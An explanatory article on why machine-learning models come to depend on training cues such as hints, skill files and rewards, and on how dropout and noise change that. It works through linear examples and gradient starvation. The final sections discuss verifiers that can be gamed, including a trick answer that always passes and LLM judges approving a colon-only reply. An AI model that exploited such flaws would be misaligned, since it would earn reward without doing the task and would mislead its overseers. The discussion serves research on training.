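# Co-adaptation to a training signal: dependence on a reward or memory cue, and noise as a remedy

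## What it means for a model to co-adapt to a training signal

A machine-learning model has co-adapted to a training signal when it works well only while that signal is present. The signal may be a hint in the model's input, written instructions, a stored memory, or feedback that arrives as the model works. If the signal was reliable throughout training, training did little to teach the model to use other information. The model may then fail when the signal is missing, or make errors by following the signal when it is wrong. Researchers have tried to prevent this by randomly withholding the signal during training or corrupting it with noise.

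*SKILLO* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in an agent that does household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game where the task might be to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. Along with the task, the agent's input included "skills", which are short files of written advice. One entry for cleaning jobs, for instance, is to go straight to the nearest sink once the object is in hand. When the skill files stayed available to the end of training, the agent completed 85.9% of tasks with the files but only 72.6% without them, which was worse than the 78.9% completed by an agent that had never seen a skill file.

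### Where the word comes from

In this field, "co-adaptation" first described the behavior of units inside a neural network. A network has many simple units, and one that responds to a pattern in the data is called a feature detector. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) describes detectors that help only when several other specific detectors are present. Such a group can fit a small set of training examples closely and then do poorly on new ones. The paper's remedy, dropout, omits a random half of the detectors on each training case, so each detector has to be useful regardless of which others are present.

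Extending the idea from a unit's neighbours to a whole outside signal is a fairly close analogy. Hinton and colleagues' description still makes sense if "the hint in the prompt" replaces "several other specific detectors". But this wider use of "co-adaptation" is not standard. *NADPEx* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which studies agents that learn from reward, uses the word for features inside the network, as Hinton did. Papers on dependence on an outside signal use other terms. Lu and colleagues write of over-reliance and prompt dependency, *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses "internalization gap", and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "hint reliance". These terms refer to different measurements.

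### Signals the model reads, and signals that only shape it

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label, the right answer, and each adjustment makes that answer a little more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model acts first and then receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward may come late, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a game in which the only real reward is 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. Training produces a policy, which is the model seen as a rule that maps a situation to an action or an answer.

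For mathematics questions, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Xia and colleagues use a verifier that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and they train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts each question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

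The model never receives 1.73, 1, or 0 as input during this procedure. The reward only determines the direction and size of the weight update. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes this point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, writing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner's stronger claim, that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake, is disputed, but the point about weight updates does not depend on it.

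A cue, by contrast, sits in the input next to the question, and the model reads it each time. Hints, skill files, retrieved memories and error messages that arrive halfway through a job are all cues, because they point towards the right answer during training and may be missing or wrong later. Trainers add cues so that the model can learn from hard questions. If all eight attempts at a question fail, each attempt's reward equals the group average, so every score relative to that average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers only about 8% of the time. A hint that raises the chance to 50% makes a mixed group almost certain (99%). The hint restores the learning signal, but the model may learn to solve the question with the hint and make little progress on solving it without one.

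Removing the reward after training normally changes nothing, because the finished policy never had it as an input. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out an exception for some agents that pursue several goals at once. These agents must choose actions based on how much reward they have already earned toward each goal, so their designers include past rewards in the input. For these agents the reward is also a cue, and they need it for as long as they operate.

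### Clean, absent and wrong cues

Three conditions are enough to find out how a model uses a cue. The model gets the cue as in training (clean), no cue (absent), or a cue that points to a wrong answer (wrong). The absent-cue condition tests for collapse, a fall in performance when the cue is removed. The wrong-cue condition tests for independent evaluation, the model's ability to judge the task from evidence other than the cue.

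This use of "collapse" is unrelated to "model collapse", in which output grows poorer and less varied as developers train successive models on material that earlier models generated. Model collapse comes from the source of the training data and can occur even when no cue is missing.

A little arithmetic shows why the wrong-cue condition is worth the trouble. Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of questions right on its own, and suppose that when a cue is present it simply adopts the cue's answer a fraction *f* of the time and works the question out otherwise. Its accuracy is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* with a clean cue, *a* with no cue, and (1 − *f*)*a* with a wrong one. Take two models that are both right 70% of the time unaided:

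| | Clean cue | Absent cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the cue's answer 20% of the time | 76% | 70% | 56% |
| Adopts the cue's answer 90% of the time | 97% | 70% | 7% |

Removing the cue does not distinguish these two models, and clean-cue scores give no reason to prefer the first. Real models are less clear-cut, since a good one would adopt right cues more often than wrong ones, but a model can still be competent without the cue and adopt a bad cue where it would otherwise have been right.

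*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in commercial language models, includes all three conditions. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question, pointing to the right option in one condition and a wrong option in another, and compared both with the same model's answers without a hint. They measured accuracy, how often the hint changed the answer, how often the model chose the hinted option, and how often its explanation mentioned the hint. They did not train the models on hints first, so the study measures susceptibility to a hint, whatever its cause. Measuring co-adaptation would require the same comparison before and after training with the cue. Lu and colleagues ran the clean and absent conditions but never supplied wrong skills, so their result is evidence only about collapse.

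The simplest summary of the first two conditions is the cue gap, which is a trained model's performance with the cue minus its performance without it. Lin and colleagues' internalization gap is the same quantity, with the skill as the cue and success as the measure of performance. For the chores agent it is 85.9 − 72.6 = 13.3 points. A small cue gap doesn't prove that an agent is good. Lu and colleagues also tried withdrawing the skills in five steps, which closed the gap: the agent scored 70.3% with them and 71.1% without. But it did worse in both conditions than the agent that never had skills.

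Xia and colleagues measure hint reliance, ρ, using correct solutions that the model wrote with a hint in view. For each solution, they divide its probability under the model with the hint by its probability without the hint, and take the logarithm. The average over correct solutions is ρ. In their example, a model is stuck on an algebra problem. The hint "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the model might have found without help, whereas a hint that gives x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) supplies the critical step. Solutions that follow from the second kind of hint are improbable without it, so ρ is high.

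The measure ρ limits how large the cue gap can be. If the model succeeds with probability *p*ₕ with the hint and *p* without it, then *p* ≥ *p*ₕ · e^(−ρ). With *p*ₕ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the model must succeed at least about 40% of the time without the hint; with ρ = 3, the minimum falls to about 4%. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the solution to keep long solutions from dominating. The inequality does not hold for the divided figure, so it is more a motivation for their method than a guarantee of their results.

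### Three reasons for a drop

A positive cue gap does not by itself establish co-adaptation. Removing the cue can lower performance because the cue held information that was available nowhere else, in which case any model would do worse. Performance can also fall because the model never learned to use other evidence that was available. Or the changed input may just be unfamiliar. A model trained on ten thousand prompts that begin with a block of advice may do worse on a prompt without one, whatever the advice contained.

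Vamplew and Foale describe a toy problem that separates the first two reasons exactly. An agent collects points of two kinds, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. On one route, it receives four points of a kind decided by a coin flip, then chooses which kind to receive four more of. If it can see which kind it received first, it chooses the other and always scores 4. Otherwise, it guesses right half the time and averages 2. A safe route always gives three points of each kind, for a score of 3. An agent trained with its past rewards in view learns to take the coin-flip route. If those rewards are then hidden, it still takes that route and averages 2, whereas an agent trained without seeing them would have learned to take the safe route and score 3.

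The blind-trained agent is a cue-free baseline, a comparable model trained from the start without the cue. It splits the cue gap in two:

(with cue − without cue) = (with cue − baseline) + (baseline − without cue)

In the toy problem, the loss of 2 points splits into two parts of 1 point each. One point is unavoidable, because no agent without the information can do better than 3. The other is lost because the agent learned to act as though the information would always be there. The chores agent's loss of 13.3 splits into the corresponding parts, 7.0 and 6.3. Missing information cannot explain the 6.3, because the baseline had no skills either. That makes the 6.3 the more interesting part, but it is also less certain, because it comes from one small model and the table gives a single figure per set-up, with no spread across repeated runs.

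Image recognition provides a much larger split of the same sort. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each picture's input values with a constant. A network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the degraded ones, but a new network trained on the degraded pictures reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 lost points reflect information missing from the pictures.

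Retraining has a known weakness as a test of what the original model used. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) observes that the new model can pick up leftover information that the old one ignored. This is a nuisance when checking an explanation of the old model, but it is useful here, where the question is roughly whether the old model left usable evidence unused.

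A cue-free baseline needs training inputs and target outputs that are both free of the cue's influence. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned models on successful runs that the same models had produced with a skill file in view. They kept the file in the training input for some copies and removed it for others, then tested all the copies without it. The copies trained without the file had task completion rates 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points higher. But the text they learned to imitate still showed the file's influence, and in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs they referred to guidance that was not in their input. These models are therefore a useful comparison but not a strict cue-free baseline.

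The baseline cannot separate the effect of unlearned evidence from that of an unfamiliar input, because both fall in the same term of the split. Separating them requires replacing the cue with neutral text of the same length and layout that contains nothing relevant to the task. If performance recovers, the missing block of text caused the drop. If performance stays low, the model probably never learned to use the rest of the evidence.

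Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, shows how to build such a control. For each data-science skill file, Huang wrote a counterpart about setting up office supplies, with the same headings and a length within 1% of the original. Models passed 67.5% of tasks with the real files, 66.9% with the office-supply files and 68.3% with no file. These differences are well within what chance would produce. Huang had not trained the models with the skill files beforehand, so the results illustrate the control but are not evidence about co-adaptation.

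Huang also cautions that such a text is "not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can change what a model does. This is a greater concern for a model that has learned to obey whatever text is in that slot, since it may try to apply advice about office supplies in a kitchen. A low score with neutral text is therefore weaker evidence than a recovery, and it makes sense to run the condition with no cue as well. Lu and colleagues have a baseline but no neutral text, so unfamiliar input could still account for some or all of their agent's 6.3-point shortfall.

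## Theory: why a reliable cue displaces other evidence, and what dropout and noise change

The chores agent that trained with skill files did worse without them than an agent that had never seen any. Training can cause this kind of loss even when it works as intended. The effect appears even in a model with two inputs and two weights, which is small enough that we can work out by hand what changes when trainers withhold the cue or add noise to it.

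### One cue and one piece of evidence

Suppose a model has to estimate a number y that varies around zero with variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). It reads two inputs. The cue, c, equals y exactly on every training example. The evidence, x, is y plus an independent measurement error e, which also has variance 1. For instance, y might be how far a patient's temperature is from normal, with c an exact figure in the patient's file and x the reading on a cheap thermometer. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

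prediction = w_c·c + w_x·x

Training looks for the weights with the lowest average squared error. Because c = y and x = y + e, the model misses by (1 − w_c − w_x)y − w_x·e, and the average of the square is

error = (1 − w_c − w_x)² + w_x²

The thermometer's own error contributes the w_x² term, which disappears only when w_x = 0. Setting w_c = 1 then removes the other term. Training therefore arrives at the weights (1, 0) and an error of zero, so the model copies the file and does not use the thermometer.

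If we remove the cue by setting c to 0, its average value, the model predicts 0 for every patient and its error is 1.0, the same as if it had no inputs. A model trained on the evidence alone would have minimized (1 − w_x)² + w_x², which gives w_x = 0.5 and an error of 0.5. The best weight is below 1 because an extreme reading is usually partly due to measurement error. Removing the cue therefore raises the error by 1.0. Half of that increase is unavoidable because no model could recover the missing information from the thermometer. A model trained without the cue would have avoided the other half.

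Real networks show the same kind of shortfall. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compares models trained with images among their inputs and then run without them to models trained without images from the start. Across 27 settings, the models that lost their images scored an average of 4.74 points lower on F1, an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points and tended to be wider in designs that mix the two kinds of input more closely.

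### What dropout and noise do to the weights

Cue dropout sets c to 0 on a random share p of the training examples. The training error is then a weighted average of the error with the cue and the error without it:

error = (1 − p)(1 − w_c − w_x)² + p(1 − w_x)² + w_x²·Var(e)

The weight w_c appears only in the first term, and w_c = 1 − w_x makes that term zero whatever w_x is. That leaves p(1 − w_x)² + w_x²·Var(e), which is lowest where its slope is zero:

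w_x = p / (p + Var(e)), w_c = 1 − w_x

At p = 0.2, the evidence gets a weight of 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 and the cue gets 5/6. The error is (1/6)² = 0.028 with the cue and (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.722 without it. At p = 0.5, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and the errors are 0.111 and 0.556.

Additive noise leaves the cue in place but makes it inexact. If c = y + n, where the noise n has variance 0.25, the training error is

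error = (1 − w_c − w_x)² + w_x² + 0.25·w_c²

Relying on the cue now adds error. The best weights are proportional to each source's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The cue has precision 4 and the evidence has precision 1. Knowing that y is usually near zero adds another 1, for a total of 6, so w_c = 4/6 and w_x = 1/6. If the noise stops after training, the error is (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.056 with a clean cue and again 0.722 without a cue.

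A rougher corruption swaps the cue for one from another example, as if some patients had the wrong file. If a fraction r of the cues stays intact, a similar calculation gives w_c = r/(2 − r²) and w_x = (1 − r²)/(2 − r²).

In the wrong-cue test, each trained model receives a cue drawn independently of y, again with variance 1. Its error is then w_c² higher than when the cue is missing, so the untreated model's error is 1 + 1 = 2. The table lists all the cases, including a model with separate rules for when the cue is present and when it is missing.

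| Training | w_c | w_x | Error, clean cue | Error, cue absent | Error, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cue, always present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Cue dropout, p = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.722 | 1.42 |
| Cue dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 1.00 |
| Additive cue noise, variance 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.056 | 0.722 | 1.17 |
| Cue swapped on 20% of examples | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.092 | 0.611 | 0.96 |
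| Cue dropout, separate rule for a missing cue | 1 or 0 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| No cue in training (baseline) | none | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

A model that always answers 0 has an error of 1.0, and the untreated model has twice that error when the cue is wrong. Of the models trained with a cue, only the one trained with swapped cues has an error below 1.0 when the cue is wrong. Its error is also lower than that of the model trained with dropout at the same 20% rate when the cue is absent, but higher when the cue is clean.

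The rows for dropout at 0.2 and additive noise have the same evidence weight because the two treatments are equivalent here, apart from the size of the cue in training. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that in linear regression both reduce to a penalty on squared weights. Ordinary dropout multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average input the same, and its penalty is then proportional to p/(1 − p). At p = 0.2 that is 0.25, the variance of the noise. With this scaling, the dropout row would have matched the noise row in every column. Noise has the better wrong-cue figure, 1.17 against 1.42, only because of how large the cue was in training, so the difference is no reason to prefer noise.

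### Noise as a penalty on large weights

The link between noise and a penalty is older and not limited to linear models. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) adds a small random amount to every input of a network and calculates the average effect on the squared error. The noise is as often positive as negative, so its direct effects cancel. The remaining effect is proportional to the variance of the noise and has two parts. One is the squared slope of the output with respect to each input, which measures how sensitive the output is to that input. The other is the curvature of the output multiplied by the difference between the output and the target. At the minimum, the output is very close to the average target, so this second part averages to nearly zero, leaving the squared slope as the penalty.

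Training with small input noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise but with a penalty on squared slopes. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is on squared weights, which is the term 0.25·w_c² in the example. The general result depends on small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. Wager and colleagues note that for linear regression the equivalence is exact for noise of any size.

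Noise penalizes reliance on whichever inputs receive it, so it matters where trainers add it. With noise of variance 0.25 on the cue alone, the weights were 0.67 for the cue and 0.17 for the evidence, which is the thermometer reading. If trainers add noise of the same variance to the thermometer reading too, its error variance rises to 1.25, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.14. Adding noise to both inputs therefore reduces the use of the evidence, which the trainers hoped to encourage.

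### A fallback or a discount

The linear model has to use the same w_x whether or not the cue is present, so under dropout w_x is a compromise between 0, which is best with the cue, and 0.5, which is best without it. A more flexible model can avoid this compromise if it can detect when the cue is missing, and usually it can. A prompt without a hint looks different from a prompt with one. Even in the worked example, an exact 0 would reveal that the cue is missing, since a real temperature difference is almost never exactly zero.

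Such a model can learn two separate rules: copy c when there is a cue, and answer x/2 when there is none. Its error is then 0 with the cue and 0.5 without it, so removing the cue adds no error beyond that due to the missing information. But a wrong cue still produces an error of 2.0, the same as without dropout. Every cue in training was right, so training never rewarded the model for checking one.

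A simple classifier that chooses between two answers behaves similarly. Suppose it gives one score to the cue and another to the evidence, and adds them to get the log-odds of the answer. Its training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. With an exact cue and some cue dropout, raising the cue's weight drives the loss towards zero on every example where the cue is present. The examples without a cue then determine how the classifier uses the evidence. With any dropout rate above zero and long enough training, the classifier learns the full evidence-only rule without needing to detect that the cue is missing, while the cue's weight keeps growing.

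Undetectably wrong cues in training teach the model to discount the cue when it is present, whereas dropout teaches a fallback for when the cue is missing. Suppose the hint points to the wrong answer on 20% of the training examples, and nothing in the hint shows which ones. The hint then favors its answer by odds of 4 to 1. If the rest of the question favors the other answer by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 4 against the hint, and the model should reject it with about 69% confidence. If the rest of the question favors the other answer by only 2 to 1, the model should go with the hint. To get both cases right, it has to evaluate the question every time.

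The model must not be able to detect the corruption from the cue alone. If the trainers' wrong hints all had odd wording, the model could learn to ignore oddly worded hints and copy the rest. The type of corruption also matters. If y, e and the added noise all follow bell curves, the linear rule with weights 4/6 and 1/6 is the best that any model can learn from additive noise. This rule discounts the cue by the same factor however much the cue and the evidence disagree. A swapped cue, however, is either exactly right or worthless, so a large disagreement with the evidence is a good sign that the cue is worthless.

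*MSNN-LINet* (2026) gives a clear example of dropout producing a fallback. The network has separate streams for different views of a scene. Trained without dropout, it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, but its streams stayed near 20% on their own. Withholding whole streams during training restored much of their independent ability. The measurements cover only missing streams, so they don't show how the network would handle a misleading one.

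Training a model to cope with missing inputs often lowers its performance when all inputs are present. *AffectVerse* (2026) reports that an emotion-recognition model trained without dropout lost 5.12% when an input was missing. A dropout rate of 0.15 reduced that gap by 63% but lowered performance with all inputs present by 0.57%. A rate of 0.30 reduced the gap to 0.66% but lowered performance with all inputs present by 1.95%, which the paper attributes to too much training on partial inputs. In theory, a model with separate rules for complete and partial inputs avoids this tradeoff, but the theory does not account for the weights and training time that the two rules share.

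Corruption also has to make the cue less informative, not just fainter. If the trainers halve the cue, so that c = y/2, training doubles its weight, the error is still zero, and the model still ignores the evidence. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. They filled the strokes with textures that matched the digit on a chosen share of training images, fitted simple classifiers on top of fixed image features, and tested them on images where the texture belonged to a different digit. The classifiers named 58.9% of these conflicting digits correctly when the texture had matched at the chance rate of 10% in training, 38.3% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 0.5% when it had always matched. Degrading the images while the texture still always matched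 raised this only to 3.8%.

Here too, the gain came with lower accuracy on test images whose textures followed the same pattern as in training. Accuracy on these images was 98.7% for classifiers trained with the perfect texture cue, 91.2% for those trained with a 75% match, and 61.7% for those trained with the chance-level cue. The best level of corruption therefore depends on how often the cue will be wrong later, which trainers may not know.

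### Why training stops teaching the evidence

The weights in the table are where training ends. How it gets there matters as well, because training moves each weight in small steps along the gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest. With the exact cue, the steps are proportional to

for w_c: 1 − w_c − w_x

for w_x: 1 − w_c − 2w_x

If both weights start at zero, both steps start at 1, so the model begins by learning to use the cue and the evidence together. The evidence weight peaks at about 0.27, when the cue weight is about 0.45. Then 1 − w_c − 2w_x turns negative, and further training brings the evidence weight back to zero. Stopping training at the peak would leave an error of 0.15 with the cue and 0.60 without it. Training further raises the error without the cue from 0.60 to 1.0, but someone who tracked only the clean-cue score would see steady improvement, because the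 error with the cue falls from 0.15 to 0.

In this example the thermometer is unreliable, so ignoring it is the right policy for as long as the cue lasts. But a model can also learn to rely too little on perfect evidence. Suppose x equals y exactly, and the cue is just as accurate but three times as large, c = 3y. Any weights that make the two contributions add up to 1 give zero error. The cue's contribution, 3w_c, grows nine times as fast as that of the evidence, because the factor of 3 enters once in the gradient and again when the weight multiplies the cue. Training stops when the contributions reach 0.9 and 0.1, because no error remains. Without the cue, the error is then 0.9² = 0.81, though x alone could have brought it to zero.

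This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for common features that slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give a general definition, under which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network wide enough to behave as a linear function of its weights. Their proof is for cross-entropy, so it doesn't cover the squared-error example above, although that example is closely related.

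With cross-entropy, the size of the correction from a training example is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. At the start, with two answers equally likely, the correction is 0.5. Once the cue has brought the probability to 99%, it is 0.01, so the example does a fiftieth as much to train any feature, including those the model has barely begun to use. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning from a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can reach zero training loss by reading the arrows, and after that, training no longer teaches it chess, although the positions in the book contain everything it needs to learn the game.

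Their first demonstration trains a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one version, the network needs both the horizontal and the vertical position to separate the classes. A slight shift of the points makes the horizontal position sufficient, though by a small margin, and the network then ignores the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and ordinary dropout did not change this. Ordinary dropout removes random units inside the network but leaves the horizontal position in the input, where the remaining units can still use it. This does not conflict with the table, where dropout withholds the cue itself.

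A penalty on large outputs did help, because it keeps the network from becoming so confident that its gradient disappears. In a digit task, the color of each digit matched its label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray digits. The researchers used the test conditions to tune the penalty, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for the remedy. They also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature stays reliable, because ignoring the weaker features may protect a model from overfitting.

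### The difference between 99% and 100%

In networks with several layers, starvation can delay learning for a long time. The weights along each pathway multiply one another, so a pathway whose weights are still tiny grows slowly. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2023) analyzes networks with two inputs, which often go through a phase of using only one. The length of this phase depends on how much of the remaining error the neglected input can explain, and the phase is longer when the network combines its inputs in a later layer. If the cue is exact and the network learns it first, no error remains, so the phase never ends.

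When the cue is slightly imperfect, the model keeps learning from the evidence, but slowly. If the cue in the worked example has an error variance of 0.01, then once the model has learned to use it, w_c is 1/1.01 and the gradient for the evidence weight is about 0.01, compared with 1 at the start. The evidence weight therefore trains about a hundred times more slowly than it did at first.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found this pattern in a two-layer network that learned from strings of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of the values at certain positions in the string. The cue was a product of fewer values, and it matched the label on a set share of examples. The network took longer to learn the true rule when the cue was simpler or more reliable. Reliability had little effect below a threshold, but above it the delay rose steeply. With unlimited fresh examples,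 the network still learned the rule perfectly in the end when the cue was 99% reliable. Even after learning the rule, it kept its representation of the cue, in largely separate units.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit on top, a 0 or a 1, and a harder picture underneath. The digit predicted the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At 100%, the networks scored 0% on the worst-performing group of test images, in which the digit and the picture could disagree. At 99% and 95%, they learned the harder picture well. Even at 100%, a simple classifier could often recover the harder picture's class from the network's internal features, so a network can represent evidence that it does not use in its answers. The classifier failed only where the gap in difficulty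 was largest, with photographs of cars and trucks.

The same researchers' work on bird photographs is the best evidence against a simple starvation explanation. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs whose background, water or land, always matched the bird. When backgrounds could conflict with birds, the network got only 38.4% right in its worst group. When the researchers replaced the background with plain gray, it got 94% right, almost matching the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds. Training with the cue had hardly impaired the network's ability to recognize birds, but a wrong cue still overrode it. The network's scores were close to the sum of a background score and a bird score, much like those of the additive classifier described earlier.

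This network had already trained on a large general collection of images, so it could probably recognize many features of birds before training with the cue. Gradient starvation prevents new learning, but the network had little left to learn. The same should apply to a language model that can solve some of its training questions before it sees a hint. Starvation would mainly affect the questions it cannot yet solve, which are the ones trainers add hints to.

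Noise also has to continue until training ends. In the worked example, going back to the exact cue returns the weights to (1, 0) from any starting point. Park and colleagues observed the same effect in networks trained on photographs overlaid with textures. After early training in which the texture matched the object only at chance, the networks got 30.5% right when texture and object conflicted. One pass through data with a highly reliable texture cut this to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero.

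### What the linear model leaves out

With linear weights and squared error, how far a cue displaces other evidence depends on how informative each is. If the cue has noise of variance Var(n), the ratio of the cue's weight to the evidence's weight, w_c/w_x, is Var(e)/Var(n), so an imperfect cue never displaces the evidence completely. In nonlinear networks, it also matters how easily the network can extract a feature from the input, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the feature's availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built data in which one feature predicted the label 90% of the time, then made a less predictive feature more available by increasing its size. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on the more available feature more than an optimal classifier would, and in some cases more than they relied on the predictive one. This bias was stronger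 in deeper networks, while linear models showed little of it.

The earlier case of c = 3y is consistent with this. Both inputs were perfect there, so the data allowed different weightings and the size of the cue could decide between them. When both inputs are imperfect, a linear model has a single best pair of weights. A nonlinear network, however, can rely more on a cue that is easy to read than on a more reliable input. A hint that states the answer in words is about as easy to read as a feature can be, so reducing its reliability to that of the other evidence might not be enough to make a model weigh the two fairly.

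The example also gives the model its evidence as a finished number, whereas a network usually has to learn how to extract the evidence first. For that case, *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that standard training learns a task's core features only if their noise is much smaller than the noise in the misleading ones. If so, the small amount of noise that gives the thermometer a weight of 1/6 might give no weight to a feature the network still has to learn.

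This theory applies only when the cue is an input whose weight training can reduce. An ordinary policy does not take the reward as an input, so adding noise to the reward does not teach the model to rely on it less.

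## Theory: why noise in a reward works differently from noise in an input

In the thermometer example, noise in the cue penalized the cue's weight, so training shrank it. A reward has no such weight. It enters only the average that training is designed to raise, where random errors cancel out.

### Why the noise cancels

Suppose a policy π produces output y with probability π(y), and y earns the reward r(y). Training tries to maximize

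average reward = Σ π(y)·r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now add fresh noise n to the reward each time, with an average of zero for every output. The average reward becomes

Σ π(y)·(r(y) + average of n) = Σ π(y)·r(y)

Every policy's average reward is the same as it would be without the noise, so the best policy is also the same. Squared error behaves differently because squaring makes positive and negative noise both positive, so they can't cancel.

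Noise in a reward averages out only if it is fresh each time. Rewards often come from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. If the reward model overrates one output by 0.3 every time, that error never averages out. Even if the model's errors average zero across all outputs, training favors the outputs with the highest scores, which tend to be the overrated ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. They call an error random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it does not depend on the question or the response. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to trigger errors of this kind but not random ones.

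### Dropout inside a reward model

Withholding a cue at random teaches a model to manage without it, but dropout in a reward model may not similarly loosen a policy's dependence on the reward. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes training an image generator to produce pictures that an aesthetic classifier would score highly. Such training often ends with the generator producing a single high-scoring image. The researchers added dropout to the classifier to preserve variety, but variety still collapsed, even at dropout rates such as 0.95.

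Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why. If average reward is all that matters, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture, since any probability elsewhere lowers the average. With dropout, the score of a picture x also depends on u, the random choice of what to drop. But u is independent of x, so we can average over u first:

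average over x and u of r_u(x) = average over x of r̃(x), where r̃(x) = average over u of r_u(x)

The new function r̃ has no randomness left in it, so it is just another fixed reward, and one picture still scores highest. Jena and colleagues describe the earlier experiment's dropout rates as above 0.95, slightly higher than the original report's example, but the argument holds at any dropout rate.

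The highest-scoring picture may change, because the average score of many thinned networks can differ from the full network's score. The proof also assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of pictures, which a real one can't. Still, Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety even when they trained only a small set of added weights.

They call this loss of variety "reward hacking" and conclude that flaws in the reward don't cause it. They are right about the loss of variety, since even a perfect reward would lead to a single best picture unless several tied for the highest reward. But the quality of that picture still depends on the reward.

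### A noisy verifier in numbers

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a pass earns a reward of 1, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is J = 0.7.

Now suppose the trainers flip 20% of the verdicts at random. Right answers then pass 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and wrong ones pass 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. J falls to 0.42, but right answers still get more reward on average. In general, flipping a fraction f of the verdicts multiplies every difference in average reward by 1 − 2f, so the ranking stays the same as long as f is below one half. Learning is slower, though, because it takes about four and a half times as many graded answers to measure the difference between right and wrong answers as precisely as before.

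Verifiers can have biases too. Suppose a confident guess with no working passes 50% of the time even when it is wrong, which gives it a bonus of 0.3 over an ordinary wrong answer. Suppose also that some trick always passes. Gupta and Joshi cite a real example, in which language models acting as judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon.

| Answer | Pass rate | Pass rate after flips | Lead over an ordinary wrong answer, before → after |
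|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 74% | 0.70 → 0.42 |
| Ordinary wrong | 20% | 32% | 0 → 0 |
| Confident guess, wrong | 50% | 50% | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Trick, wrong | 100% | 80% | 0.80 → 0.48 |

The flips multiply every lead by 0.6, so the trick still beats a right answer, and the style bonus is still worth 43% as much as being right (0.3/0.7 = 0.18/0.42).

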